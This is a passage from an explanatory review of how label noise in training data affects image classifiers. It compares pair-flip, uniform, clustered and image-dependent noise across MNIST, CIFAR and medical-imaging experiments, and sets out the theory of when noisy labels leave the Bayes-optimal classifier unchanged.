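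They ran the experiment both with and without the clean class among the possible replacement labels, and the clean class did equally well either way. This is surprising because, if the clean class is "dog" and every label in the other nine classes is wrong, including "dog" among the replacements means that about half of all images labelled "dog" show something else. But every actual dog still has the correct label, as every CIFAR-10 photograph did in the white-noise experiment.

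Accuracy on the clean class measures only how many dogs the network recognises. It doesn't include the cats and frogs that the network wrongly calls dogs, and those errors would matter to someone searching a photo collection for dogs.

Noise in some classes can also affect others by making the network's shared features less useful. Khanal and Kanan split CIFAR-100 into two tasks of 50 classes each. A network trained on the first task alone reached 75.6% accuracy, and training it on both tasks together raised this to 79.5%. As they corrupted more of the second task's labels, the gain shrank, and at full corruption it disappeared. Accuracy on the first task did not fall much below 75.6%, so the noisy classes did little harm beyond removing the gain.

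### Benchmarks where ordinary training fails

The results so far suggest that ordinary networks do fairly well, at least below the tipping point. But papers that propose methods for handling label noise usually include an ordinary network as a baseline, and it often does badly at 40% or 45% pair flips.

Han and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network for 200 passes through the data and averaged the test accuracy over the last ten. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, trained a 32-layer ResNet without stopping early. Here are the results for ordinary training, with uniform noise for comparison:

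| Study | Dataset | Pair-flip rate | Accuracy | Uniform noise rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | MNIST | 45% | 56.5% | 50% | 66.1% |
| Han and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 45% | 49.5% | 50% | 48.9% |
| Han and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 45% | 32.0% | 50% | 25.2% |
| Pleiss and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 40% | 56.3% | 40% | 56.7% |
| Pleiss and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 40% | 38.2% | 40% | 37.5% |

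These are all final accuracies. Han and colleagues also plotted accuracy during training on MNIST. They say it first reached "a very high level" and then gradually decreased, but they give no figures for the peaks.

The type of noise mattered little by the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the correct label leads by 10 points under 45% pair flips and by 44 points under 50% uniform noise, but the final accuracies are within a point of each other. In the CIFAR-10 rows, accuracy is close to the share of training labels that are correct. Han and colleagues note the same match for pair flips on MNIST. One would expect this from a network that had memorised its training labels and gave each test image the label of the most similar training image, like the nearest-neighbour classifier with *K* = 1. The accuracy of such a network depends on the noise rate and not on the margin.

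At lower noise rates, pair flips don't look especially harmful either. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% pair flips and 89.2% with 20% uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is five points higher with pair flips than with uniform noise.

The type of noise matters more when repairing the damage. Pleiss and colleagues developed a method that removes training examples whose assigned label scores poorly against the other classes during training. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 87.5%. With 40% pair flips, it raised accuracy only from 56.3% to 58.7%. When two in five birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a high score for birds in general, so the wrong labels no longer stand out.

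### What "40% asymmetric noise" means on CIFAR-10

Some newer results look much better, partly because the benchmark is easier than its name suggests. In *Drainage*, Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025) trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. The network reached 82.5% accuracy with 40% asymmetric noise and 77.9% with 45%, compared with 92.2% on clean labels.

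But this noise affects only four of the ten classes: trucks, birds and deer, as in the common recipe, and cats, some of which are labelled as dogs. At a nominal noise rate of 45%, only 18% of all training labels are wrong. If the other six classes kept an accuracy of about 92%, as the results of Khanal and Kanan suggest they might, the four noisy classes would have averaged around 57%. That is no better than the final MNIST result of Han and colleagues at the same flip rate.

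Even this recipe varies between papers. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) relabels some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats, so five classes are noisy and a nominal 40% noise rate corrupts 20% of all labels. Comparing accuracies across papers is risky without checking which classes the noise affects.

The CIFAR-100 version sorts the 100 classes into 20 groups of five related classes and flips some of each class's labels to the next class in its group, so there are no clean classes to raise the average. The accuracy of Taha and colleagues' 34-layer ResNet fell from 70.1% on clean labels to 41.6% at 40% noise and 34.8% at 45%.

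### Why the experiments disagree

The starkest conflict is between two experiments on MNIST. Rolnick and colleagues saw little harm from the bias at δ = 0.5, while the network of Han and colleagues ended at 56.5% with 45% pair flips. The designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Dilution, α = 20, δ = 0.5 | Replacement, 45% pair flips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 14.3% | 55% |
| Most common wrong label | 11.9% | 45% |
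| Margin, in points | 2.4 | 10 |
| Total training labels | 1.26 million | 60,000 |
| Labels per image | 21 | 1 |
| Length of training | no stopping rule given | 200 passes |

The margin can't explain the difference, because the experiment with the larger margin had the worse result.

The number of labels is a more plausible explanation. Each digit has about 6,000 training images. In the dilution experiment, those images have about 18,000 correct labels and 15,000 of the most common wrong one, a lead of 3,000. With pair flips, they have 3,300 correct labels and 2,700 wrong ones, a lead of only 600.

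Yet the smaller dataset contains enough information to do far better than 56.5%. Co-teaching, Han and colleagues' method, trains two networks together, and each selects its lowest-loss examples for the other to learn from. It reached 87.6% on the same noisy digits with the default settings, and 97.9% when the networks discarded about 56% of each batch. The method requires the noise rate as an input, and the researchers compared these settings by test accuracy, so 97.9% may be somewhat optimistic. Pleiss and colleagues trained a network on only the correctly labelled images in CIFAR-10. With 40% of the labels removed, it still reached 89.2%. The ordinary network had the same correct labels but scored more than 30 points lower because it also learned from the wrong ones.

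In the dilution experiment, reusing images could have protected the network from memorising wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues found no such effect in their check with new images under uniform noise, but they didn't repeat the check for biased labels.

The length of training probably matters most. Priebe and colleagues and Han and colleagues used the same pair flips, at the same 45% rate, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one label per image. Priebe and colleagues stopped after three or ten passes and found that networks could tolerate noise up to the 50% limit. Han and colleagues continued for 200 passes and saw accuracy rise and then fall. Drory and colleagues, whose networks also resisted pair flips, set aside a tenth of the training images to decide when to stop. The networks and optimisers differed between these studies, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the data and the network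 stayed the same within each of Han and colleagues' runs, so differences in them can't explain why accuracy rose and then fell.

The same training run can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on which accuracy a paper reports. *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning* (2026), which deals with uniform noise, reports the test accuracy from the pass with the best validation accuracy, because later passes may overfit the noise. Pleiss and colleagues chose not to stop early because they assumed no clean validation set was available.

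Clean labels may not be necessary for this purpose. Under 45% pair flips, the predictions of a network that classifies every image correctly will match 55% of held-out noisy labels. If a network has fallen to 55% accuracy by copying the noise, its predictions will match only about 50.5%, provided its errors are unrelated to the errors in the held-out labels. With 6,000 held-out images, the sampling error is about 0.6 points, so the decline should be detectable.

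Memorising individual images is unlikely to explain every failure. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, worked with CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. They kept the network fixed and trained only a prompt of 16 vectors placed before each class name, which leaves little room for memorising thousands of separate labels. Across nine datasets, ordinary training with 40% uniform noise gave an average accuracy of 78.1% over the last five of 50 passes. With 40% pair flips, the average was 54.8%, lower than the roughly 62% that CLIP achieved without prompt training.

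Li and colleagues blame the strong pushes that cross-entropy produces when a label contradicts a confident prediction. Under uniform noise, these pushes point towards many different classes and partly cancel out, but under pair flips they all point towards the same wrong class. When the researchers changed the loss to suppress these pushes, average accuracy under 40% pair flips rose to 79.3%, with the same labels and the same number of passes.

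## Experiments with errors concentrated on particular kinds of image

The annotator in the earlier example labels every poodle "cat", and poodles are a tenth of all dogs. "Dog" leads by 80 percentage points across all dog photographs, but "cat" leads by 100 among poodles. Collecting more photographs labelled by the same annotator would not change either margin.

A network's prediction for a new poodle depends on which training images it treats as similar. If it groups poodles with other dogs, about nine in ten of those images are labelled correctly, and it will probably predict "dog". If it has learned to distinguish poodles from other dogs, nearly all the similar images are labelled "cat", so it will probably predict "cat".

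### The nearest-neighbour account

Drory and colleagues propose that a network tends to predict the plurality label, meaning the most common label among the training images closest to the test image in the network's feature space. The layer just before the class scores turns each image into a list of numbers (256 in several of their networks), and two images are close in this space if their lists are similar.

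Their main evidence comes from softmax outputs. In one experiment they replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels with labels drawn from all ten classes. Any neighbourhood of dog pictures should then have about 73% "dog" labels and 3% of each other label, and the network's typical outputs for test images were close to those figures. On MNIST they relabelled whole groups of similar digits. The network then gave the wrong label to test images that resembled the relabelled digits and the correct label to those that resembled the untouched ones.

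They also directly compared the softmax output for each CIFAR-10 test image with the proportions of each label among its nearest training images. The median chi-square distance between the two was 0.143, and the example histograms at about that distance look much alike. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the network had trained on clean labels, so for most images both the output and the neighbours' labels would strongly favour one class anyway. The researchers also chose the best-fitting number of neighbours, between 10 and 300, separately for each image.

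### The plurality formula

If the account is right, a network errs when a wrong label happens to win the local vote, and the probability of that is a matter of counting. Suppose each of *K* neighbours independently has the label "dog" with probability *p*, "cat" with probability *q* and "fish" with probability *r*. For a test image of a dog, the chance of a correct prediction is

*Q* = Σ [*K*! / (*x*! *y*! *z*!)] · *p*ˣ · *q*ʸ · *r*ᶻ

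where *x*, *y* and *z* are the numbers of "dog", "cat" and "fish" labels. The sum runs over every split of the *K* labels in which *x* is larger than both *y* and *z*. The fraction counts the ways to arrange a given split among the neighbours, and the powers give the probability of each arrangement. More classes simply add more factors. A tie counts as an error.

With two labels and 40% pair flips, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4. Among three neighbours, all three labels are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is correct 64.8% of the time. At the same noise rate, the majority is correct about 75% of the time with 11 neighbours and about 98% with 101. For the poodles, *p* is 0, so the correct label loses however many neighbours vote.

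The neighbours may also include images of other classes. Drory and colleagues account for this by applying the noise to the true class proportions in the neighbourhood. Suppose a dog looks rather like a cat, so that 70% of its neighbours are dogs and 30% are cats, and 40% of each class is labelled as the other. Then 54% of the neighbours are labelled "dog", made up of correctly labelled dogs (0.7 × 0.6) and mislabelled cats (0.3 × 0.4). With 101 neighbours, the correct label is in the majority only about 79% of the time. Even when noise is scattered evenly, it therefore mainly harms images that were already hard to classify.

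The formula matched the measured accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers very well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it matched networks less closely. Each value of *K* gives a different theoretical curve, and nobody knows which *K* a network corresponds to, so one can to some extent choose a curve that fits. The overall shape of the networks' accuracy curves is more convincing evidence, because it changes with the type of noise as the account predicts, including the late collapses under pair flips and uniform noise.

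### Relabelling whole clusters

Concentrated noise is a sharper test of the account, which predicts almost no resistance to it. To create this noise, Drory and colleagues first trained a network on clean labels and used its features to measure similarity between images. They then split each class into clusters with *k*-means, which alternates between assigning every point to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. In each class, they picked one cluster and gave all its images the same wrong label. This corrupted about 10% of the labels with ten clusters per class, and about 50% with two.

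With 20% of MNIST labels changed, accuracy was about 100% when the errors were scattered at random and about 80% when they were concentrated, as predicted. When errors are concentrated, almost all of a test digit's neighbours are wrongly labelled if it is in a relabelled region and correctly labelled if it is elsewhere. Accuracy should therefore be about 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of labels changed.

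Networks that memorise scattered errors can also end up with accuracy near 1 − ε, but better training recovers much of what they lost. A relabelled cluster, however, has almost no correct labels nearby to outnumber the wrong ones.

Real annotators will rarely mislabel every image of a kind, so this noise is artificial. The same 20% of wrong labels could do more damage if they were spread over more of the dataset. A wrong label needs only slightly more than half the labels in a region to outnumber the correct one, and further errors there add nothing. If someone mislabelled just over half of the images in regions covering nearly 40% of the dataset, wrong labels would be in the majority in all of those regions, and a classifier that always predicted the most common local label would be about 60% accurate.

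### Whether the network can tell the affected images apart

The clusters in that experiment came from a trained network's own features, so a network would probably be able to separate them. In other cases the affected images may look like the rest.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested both situations on mammograms in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. Their network classified breast tissue as low or high density. The images came from three manufacturers' machines, and a network could tell perfectly which manufacturer's machine had produced each image. In one manufacturer's images at a time, the researchers relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two high-density categories as low density. For comparison, they did the same in a random third of the dataset, which no network could distinguish from the rest.

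When the mislabelled third was chosen at random, the network's true positive rate (the share of high-density images it recognised) fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%. When the errors were confined to images from Fujifilm machines, which made up 2.7% of the total, the rate for those images fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. The rates for the other two manufacturers' images changed by less than one percentage point.

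Yet roughly 70% of the high-density Fujifilm images still had the correct label, so a local vote would have classified them correctly. The decision threshold is probably the explanation. Stanley and colleagues used one threshold for all machines, set so that 10% of all low-density images would be classified as high-density. If the network's outputs follow the local label proportions, the noise lowers the scores for high-density Fujifilm images, and more of them fall below a threshold that suits the other machines. The false positive rate for Fujifilm also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, which is consistent with a downward shift in scores.

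Errors in the labels used to set the threshold made the results worse. When the relabelling affected Hologic machines, which produced 89% of the images, the true positive rate for Hologic was 89.8% with a threshold based on clean labels and 51.8% with one based on biased labels. Mislabelled high-density images count as false positives when the model classifies them correctly, so the threshold has to rise to limit the number of false positives.

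In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), researchers used several medical datasets and patient groups, and mislabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative. They also measured how well a network could identify the group from the image, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Below 0.9 they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, and above it the loss for the mislabelled group grew. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) attributes this to whether the network uses the same mapping from image to label for both groups. When it can't separate the groups, it does, so the mislabelled group benefits from the other's correct labels. A network that is better at detecting differences between images can therefore be more vulnerable to this kind of noise.

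### Five patterns on artificial data

In real images it is hard to say exactly how far a picture lies from the boundary between two classes. Oyen and colleagues used artificial data for which they could calculate it, with each class a bell-shaped cloud of points and some of the clouds overlapping. They compared five patterns of noise:

| Pattern | Points most likely to get a wrong label | Which wrong label |
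|---|---|---|
| Uniform-x | all equally likely | drawn in proportion to each wrong class's probability at that point |
| Resampling | points that fit their own class poorly | same |
| Inverse resampling | points that fit their own class well | same |
| GapMin | points nearest a class boundary | the most probable wrong class |
| GapMax | points farthest from any boundary | the most probable wrong class |

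The harm depended on which points got a wrong label. GapMax did the most damage, significantly lowering a small network's accuracy at noise rates of only 10% and 20%, far below the 50% at which even pair flips reach their tipping point. Uniform-x was statistically indistinguishable from ordinary class-biased noise, although its wrong labels depended on the point.

Errors on the clearest examples do the most harm. Consider 100 images near the boundary between dogs and cats, so ambiguous that 60 are dogs and 40 are cats. The best single prediction for this region is "dog", which is right 60 times. If somebody relabels all 60 dogs as cats, the network will predict "cat" and be right 40 times, a loss of 20 correct predictions. Now take 100 images far from the boundary, 95 of them dogs. Relabelling those 95 dogs as cats reduces the number of correct predictions from 95 to 5, a loss of 90.

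Wrong labels near the boundary between cats and dogs also shift it only slightly, whereas dogs labelled "cat" far from the boundary create a separate "cat" region among the dogs, and the network misclassifies every clear picture of a dog that falls there.

But such an island forms only where errors are dense. By the same reasoning, "dog" loses its lead in the ambiguous region once a sixth of the dogs there are mislabelled, while in the clear region nearly half must be. GapMax can do so much damage at a low overall noise rate because it concentrates the errors in a few places.

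These experiments used only 100 training points per class and a network with two hidden layers of ten units each. In five dimensions rather than two, GapMax was still the worst pattern at low noise rates, but the difference between image-dependent and class-biased noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew. The size of the effect in two dimensions therefore doesn't reliably predict its size with photographs.

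### Four kinds of noise on the same images

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* compares four kinds of noise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The class-biased noise followed the confusions of a trained network. For the concentrated noise, the researchers relabelled clusters of similar images. For the fourth kind, they used a network to find the images that most resembled another class and gave them that class's label. These are the test accuracies:

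| Noise rate | Uniform | Class-biased | Clusters | Near a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 25% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| 45% | 88% | 86% | 70% | 67% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| 65% | 85% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

The two kinds of image-dependent noise do more harm than class-biased noise at rates up to 55%, but less at 75%. This makes sense if the network learns the most common label among similar images. Class-biased noise affects every image of a class alike, so the correct label stays the most common in nearly all groups of similar images until the noise rate is high enough to change that in nearly all of them at once. Concentrated errors start to outnumber correct labels in some groups at low noise rates, but leave the correct label most common in others even at high rates.

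Oyen and colleagues saw the same crossover on CIFAR-10, where they chose the images to mislabel by visual similarity to other classes. With 60% of labels wrong and two possible wrong classes, image-dependent noise reduced CleanLab's accuracy from 73.1% to 56.9%. With only one wrong class, 60% is past the tipping point for class-biased noise, and accuracy was higher with image-dependent noise, at 32.1% against 21.7%.

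On Fashion-MNIST, errors near a boundary did the most harm, which also seems to contradict GapMax. But a network trained with very little noise classifies about 91% of these images correctly, so only about a tenth of them are hard. To reach a noise rate of 35%, the researchers had to relabel many images that a network would have classified easily. The errors therefore covered a large part of each class, and throughout that part the wrong label was more common than the correct one. On CIFAR-100, the more difficult dataset, clustered errors did the most harm. At 35% noise, accuracy was 31% with clustered errors, 38% with errors near a boundary and 52% with either uniform or class-biased noise.

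Clustered errors were also more harmful in newer experiments. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, picked random points within each class on a two-dimensional map of CLIP's features and gave every image within a certain radius the label of the nearest other class. They chose this pattern after noticing that some human labelling errors form similar clusters. With 35% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, ordinary training reached 75.4% accuracy with clustered errors and 84.4% with errors near a network's decision boundary. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 46.2% and 63.4%.

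The 75.4% is about ten points better than expected from the 1 − ε rule. This may be because a network trained from scratch groups images differently from CLIP, so some of the clusters were less concentrated for the network than on the map.

The number of neighbours matters here too. Lim and colleagues tested an existing method that draws replacement labels from 10 to 50 neighbours in CLIP's feature space. In a tight cluster of errors, all of those neighbours may be mislabelled. The researchers therefore combined the labels of 100 neighbours to reach correctly labelled images outside the cluster. This raised accuracy under 35% clustered noise from 50.3% to 58.8% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only one percentage point.

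### More data and held-out labels help less

When errors are scattered, a larger dataset gives each image more neighbours, so their majority label is more reliable. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* tests this on Fashion-MNIST with 35% noise. Under uniform noise, accuracy rose from 82% to 89% when the training set grew from 10% of the images to all of them. When the errors were near a boundary between classes, the extra images brought more wrong labels of the same kind in the same places, and accuracy went from 77% to 76%.

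Held-out noisy labels also become misleading, because the network's errors are now correlated with the errors in those labels. At 35% noise, the Fashion-MNIST network matched 58% of the held-out noisy labels under uniform noise and 83% when the errors lay near a boundary, but its accuracy on correct labels was 89% and 76% respectively. Someone who had only noisy labels to compare the two classifiers would have chosen the less accurate one.

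Methods that filter out suspicious labels can have the same difficulty. Islam and colleagues, who created label noise by having classifiers label degraded images, found that the wrong labels were often concentrated in what they call attractor classes. Under one kind of pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 images with these labels. In the first row, imperfect classifiers labelled undamaged images, and the wrong labels were much less concentrated.

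| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers, undamaged images | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |

Ordinary training lost three or four points, and Co-teaching lost more than twenty. Co-teaching relies on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones. When thousands of similar images share the same wrong label, they are easy to fit, so the method may keep them and discard correctly labelled images.

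Islam and colleagues also measured how much the label probabilities varied between images of the same class. By that measure, the contrast noise depended slightly less on the individual image than the noise from imperfect classifiers did, yet Co-teaching did far worse on the contrast noise. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing the direction of the errors as well as how strongly they depend on the image.

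### Where the account is only approximate

Drory and colleagues call their formula a first-order approximation for networks. The training labels complicate it because they help to shape the feature space. Training on poodles labelled "cat" pushes a network to move poodles away from other dogs, which makes the vote among their neighbours more one-sided. But the formula treats the neighbourhoods as given, and the researchers estimated their composition from a network trained on clean labels.

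*DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) found that a deep network's predictions agreed almost completely with a vote among 30 neighbours in the network's own feature space. Two simple classifiers that draw straight boundaries through the same space also agreed with the network very well. The agreement with voting therefore doesn't show that networks work by voting, because almost any sensible rule will give the same answers once a network has separated the classes.

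The resemblance also depends on when training stops. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the outputs for test images moved away from the neighbours' vote once the networks had memorised the training set. They saw a similar change with correct labels when they encouraged overfitting by using a small training set and removing the usual safeguards. Drory and colleagues used early stopping, so their experiments mostly describe networks before memorisation. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses this sequence mathematically for a two-layer convolutional network on simplified data. The network first fits the correctly labelled examples and ignores the others, then later memorises the wrong labels.

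The first phase of training offers less protection against wrong labels when the errors depend on the image. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained a network on clean labels, averaged its outputs over the whole of training, and relabelled the images to which it had given the highest probability for a wrong class. Networks fitted these wrong labels more easily than uniform ones. Their accuracy peaked at a much lower level than under uniform noise and then fell by less, so stopping training at the right moment helped less. On MNIST, accuracy started to drop very early in training, and final accuracy was 94.1%, 85.6%, 75.8% and 65.8% for noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

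## Theory: which noise leaves the best possible classifier unchanged

In an experiment, low accuracy can come from the noise itself, from too few labels or from training for too long. Assuming unlimited data removes the last two causes. A classifier can then learn exactly how often each label occurs on each kind of image, so noise lowers its accuracy only if the most common label is not the right prediction.

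The best possible classifier, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, predicts the most probable class for every image. It makes the fewest mistakes on average, but it can still be wrong. If a blurry picture shows a dog with probability 0.7 and a cat with probability 0.3, the best prediction is "dog", which is wrong 30% of the time. Label noise leaves this classifier unchanged if, for every image, the most probable noisy label is the same as the most probable true class.

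### From class probabilities to label probabilities

Let *p*ₖ be the probability that an image belongs to class *k*, and *q*ₖ the probability that it carries the label *k*. If the noise depends only on the class, then

*q*ₖ = Σ *p*ᵢ · *T*ᵢₖ

where the sum runs over all the classes *i* and *T* is the transition matrix. An image can get the label "dog" because it shows a dog and the label is correct, or because it shows something else and the label is wrong. The sum adds up these possibilities.

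Under uniform noise with *c* classes, class *k* keeps its label with probability 1 − ε, and every other class gets the label *k* with probability ε/(*c* − 1). The other classes have a total probability of 1 − *p*ₖ, so

*q*ₖ = (1 − ε) · *p*ₖ + [ε/(*c* − 1)] · (1 − *p*ₖ) = [1 − *c*ε/(*c* − 1)] · *p*ₖ + ε/(*c* − 1)

The factor in front of *p*ₖ is the margin for uniform noise. Uniform noise therefore multiplies every class probability by the margin and then adds the same constant to each. The order stays the same while the margin is positive, which means until the noise rate reaches (*c* − 1)/*c*. Here is what happens to an ambiguous image with three possible classes:

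| Noise rate | Label "dog" | Label "cat" | Label "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 66.7% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

At 40% the gaps have shrunk to two fifths of their size, but "dog" still leads. Beyond two thirds, the order reverses.

### The theorem for uniform noise

Priebe and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about learning. Suppose a method estimates the label probabilities and predicts the label with the highest estimate. The estimates are consistent if their absolute errors, summed over the classes and averaged over images, shrink to zero as the dataset grows. If the estimates are consistent and the noise rate is below (*c* − 1)/*c*, the method's error on correct labels approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier as the dataset grows, even if the noise rate is unknown.

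The theorem depends mainly on the consistency assumption, which Priebe and colleagues take from earlier proofs about particular networks. Some of those networks have fewer parameters than training examples, and others have more but need a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps. The networks in their own experiments had no such guarantee. A network that has memorised its training labels tends to put almost all its probability on one label, which is a poor estimate of proportions like 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

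A method can also fail because it is too rigid. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, generated points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, with 90% of the points in one cloud, and flipped 30% of the labels in each. The lowest possible error was 7.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier approaches this figure as the data grow, despite the noise. Linear discriminant analysis fits one bell-shaped cloud to each labelled class and draws a straight boundary between them. Its error settles at about 8.6%, according to the paper's formula for unlimited data. The wrong labels turn each labelled class into a mixture of two clouds, and linear discriminant analysis puts the boundary in the wrong place because it treats each mixture as a single cloud.

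### Fewer wrong classes and an earlier tipping point

Now suppose that the errors for each class are spread evenly over only *s* wrong classes. An image that clearly belongs to one class gets its correct label with probability 1 − ε and each of the *s* wrong labels with probability ε/*s*. The correct label leads if 1 − ε is greater than ε/*s*, which simplifies to

ε < *s*/(*s* + 1)

The total number of classes does not appear in this formula, so pair flips (*s* = 1) have a tipping point of 50% in any dataset. When the errors reach all the other classes, *s* = *c* − 1 and the formula gives (*c* − 1)/*c*, as before.

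Oyen and colleagues extend this to ambiguous images with the formula

*q*ₖ = [1 − ε(*s* + 1)/*s*] · *p*ₖ + ε/*s*

This formula is only correct if every other class that the image might belong to has a share ε/*s* of its labels flipped to class *k*, which cannot be true for all the labels at once when *s* is smaller than *c* − 1. With ten classes and 40% pair flips, for example, the formula gives label probabilities that add up to 4.2 instead of 1. It resembles the formula for uniform noise and, if it were correct, would preserve the order of the classes in the same way.

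The error matters when the wrong classes overlap. Take 40% pair flips in a circle, with dogs mislabelled as cats, cats as fish and fish as dogs, and an image that shows a dog with probability 0.6 and a cat with probability 0.4. The label probabilities are:

- "dog": 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- "cat": 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48
- "fish": 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

"Cat" is the most common label even though the image is more likely to show a dog and the noise rate is below 50%. The formula would wrongly give "dog" 0.52, because it doesn't account for dogs being mislabelled as cats while only fish are mislabelled as dogs. At this noise rate, "dog" becomes the most common label only when the probability of a dog exceeds 75%. If dogs and cats were mislabelled as each other instead, the formula would be right for both, and "dog" would lead by 0.52 to 0.48.

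The tipping point *s*/(*s* + 1) is therefore exact for images with a definite class, but it can be too high for ambiguous images, even when every class has the same noise rate.

### When every image has a definite class

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a general result for class-biased noise. They assume that:

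- the noise depends only on the class;
- the correct label is the most probable one in every class;
- some available classifier gets every image right, so the classes do not overlap.

Under these conditions, the classifier that matches the most noisy labels is also the most accurate on correct labels. It matches a fraction 1 − ε of the noisy labels.

The reason is simple. A classifier that calls a dog a dog matches the noisy label with the probability of a correct label for dogs. If it calls the dog a cat, it matches with the lower probability that a dog is labelled "cat". Each mistake therefore lowers the expected number of matches by at least the smallest margin in the matrix. This also limits how many mistakes a nearly optimal classifier can make:

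error on correct labels ≤ (best possible match rate − actual match rate) / smallest margin

With 45% pair flips, the best possible match rate is 55% and the margin is 10 points. A classifier that matches 54% of new noisy labels, one point below the best possible rate, is wrong on at most 10% of images. If the margin were one point, as in the most diluted MNIST data, the same one-point shortfall would be compatible with any accuracy.

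The limit of 1 − ε applies to new labels from the same source, so a network can still match every label in its training set. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight points whose labels are each wrong with probability 1/4. With one label per point, a classifier can match all eight labels, but it then gets only 75% of the points right. In an example with 32 labels, some points have conflicting labels, so the best classifier could match only 75% of the labels, but it got every point right.

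Nearly every handwritten digit has a definite class, so the theorem should hold closely for MNIST. Han and colleagues' poor result with 45% pair flips must therefore come from the limited number of labels or from the training method.

The same argument works for image-dependent noise if the correct label is the most probable one on every image. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, call this the clean-labels-domination assumption. The poodles that an annotator always labels "cat" violate it. Zhou and colleagues argue that a method without other information needs this assumption, because any method that learned to reject the most common label would fail on data where that label is correct.

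Some loss functions directly favour the most common label. One is the mean absolute error, which equals 2 − 2*u* when the network gives the labelled class a probability of *u*. If an image's labels are 60% "dog", 35% "cat" and 5% "fish", this loss is lowest on average when the network puts all its probability on "dog". Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match those proportions. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, both losses lead to the prediction "dog", so any advantage of mean absolute error must come from how it behaves on limited data. Neither loss corrects the prediction if the most common label is wrong.

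### When classes overlap

If classes overlap, the correct label can be the most common one in both of two classes and still lose on many images. Suppose that dogs keep their correct label 90% of the time and cats 60% of the time, with all the errors going to the other class. The margins are 80 points for dogs and 20 for cats. An image that shows a dog with probability *p* gets the label "dog" with probability

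0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

The probability that an image's noisy label is "dog" exceeds 0.5 when *p*, the probability that its true label is "dog", exceeds 0.2. The Bayes-optimal classifier for the true labels switches from "cat" to "dog" at *p* = 0.5, so a classifier that has learned the noisy labels perfectly gives the less probable class to every image with *p* between 0.2 and 0.5.

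Suppose 30 of 100 images with *p* = 0.3 show dogs and 70 show cats. On average, 27 of the dogs and 28 of the cats get the label "dog", so 55 images are labelled "dog" and 45 "cat". A classifier that predicts the majority label is then right 30 times instead of 70. A larger dataset would not fix this, because the expected share of "dog" labels would still be 55%.

With noise rates ε₁ for dogs and ε₂ for cats, the switch happens at

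*p* = (½ − ε₂) / (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)

provided that the two rates add up to less than 1. If they are equal, the switch stays at one half, which is why uniform noise does no harm here. Cannings and colleagues give an equivalent condition that also allows the noise rates to vary from image to image. Where the noisier class is the more probable one, its lead over the other class must exceed the difference between the two noise rates divided by 1 minus their sum. In the example that is 0.3/0.5, or 60 points, so an image must be at least 80% likely to show a cat before "cat" wins.

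How much this matters depends on how many images fall in the gap. Few handwritten digits are that ambiguous. Overlap is probably more common in medical diagnosis, where even an expert may not be able to tell from a scan whether a patient is ill.

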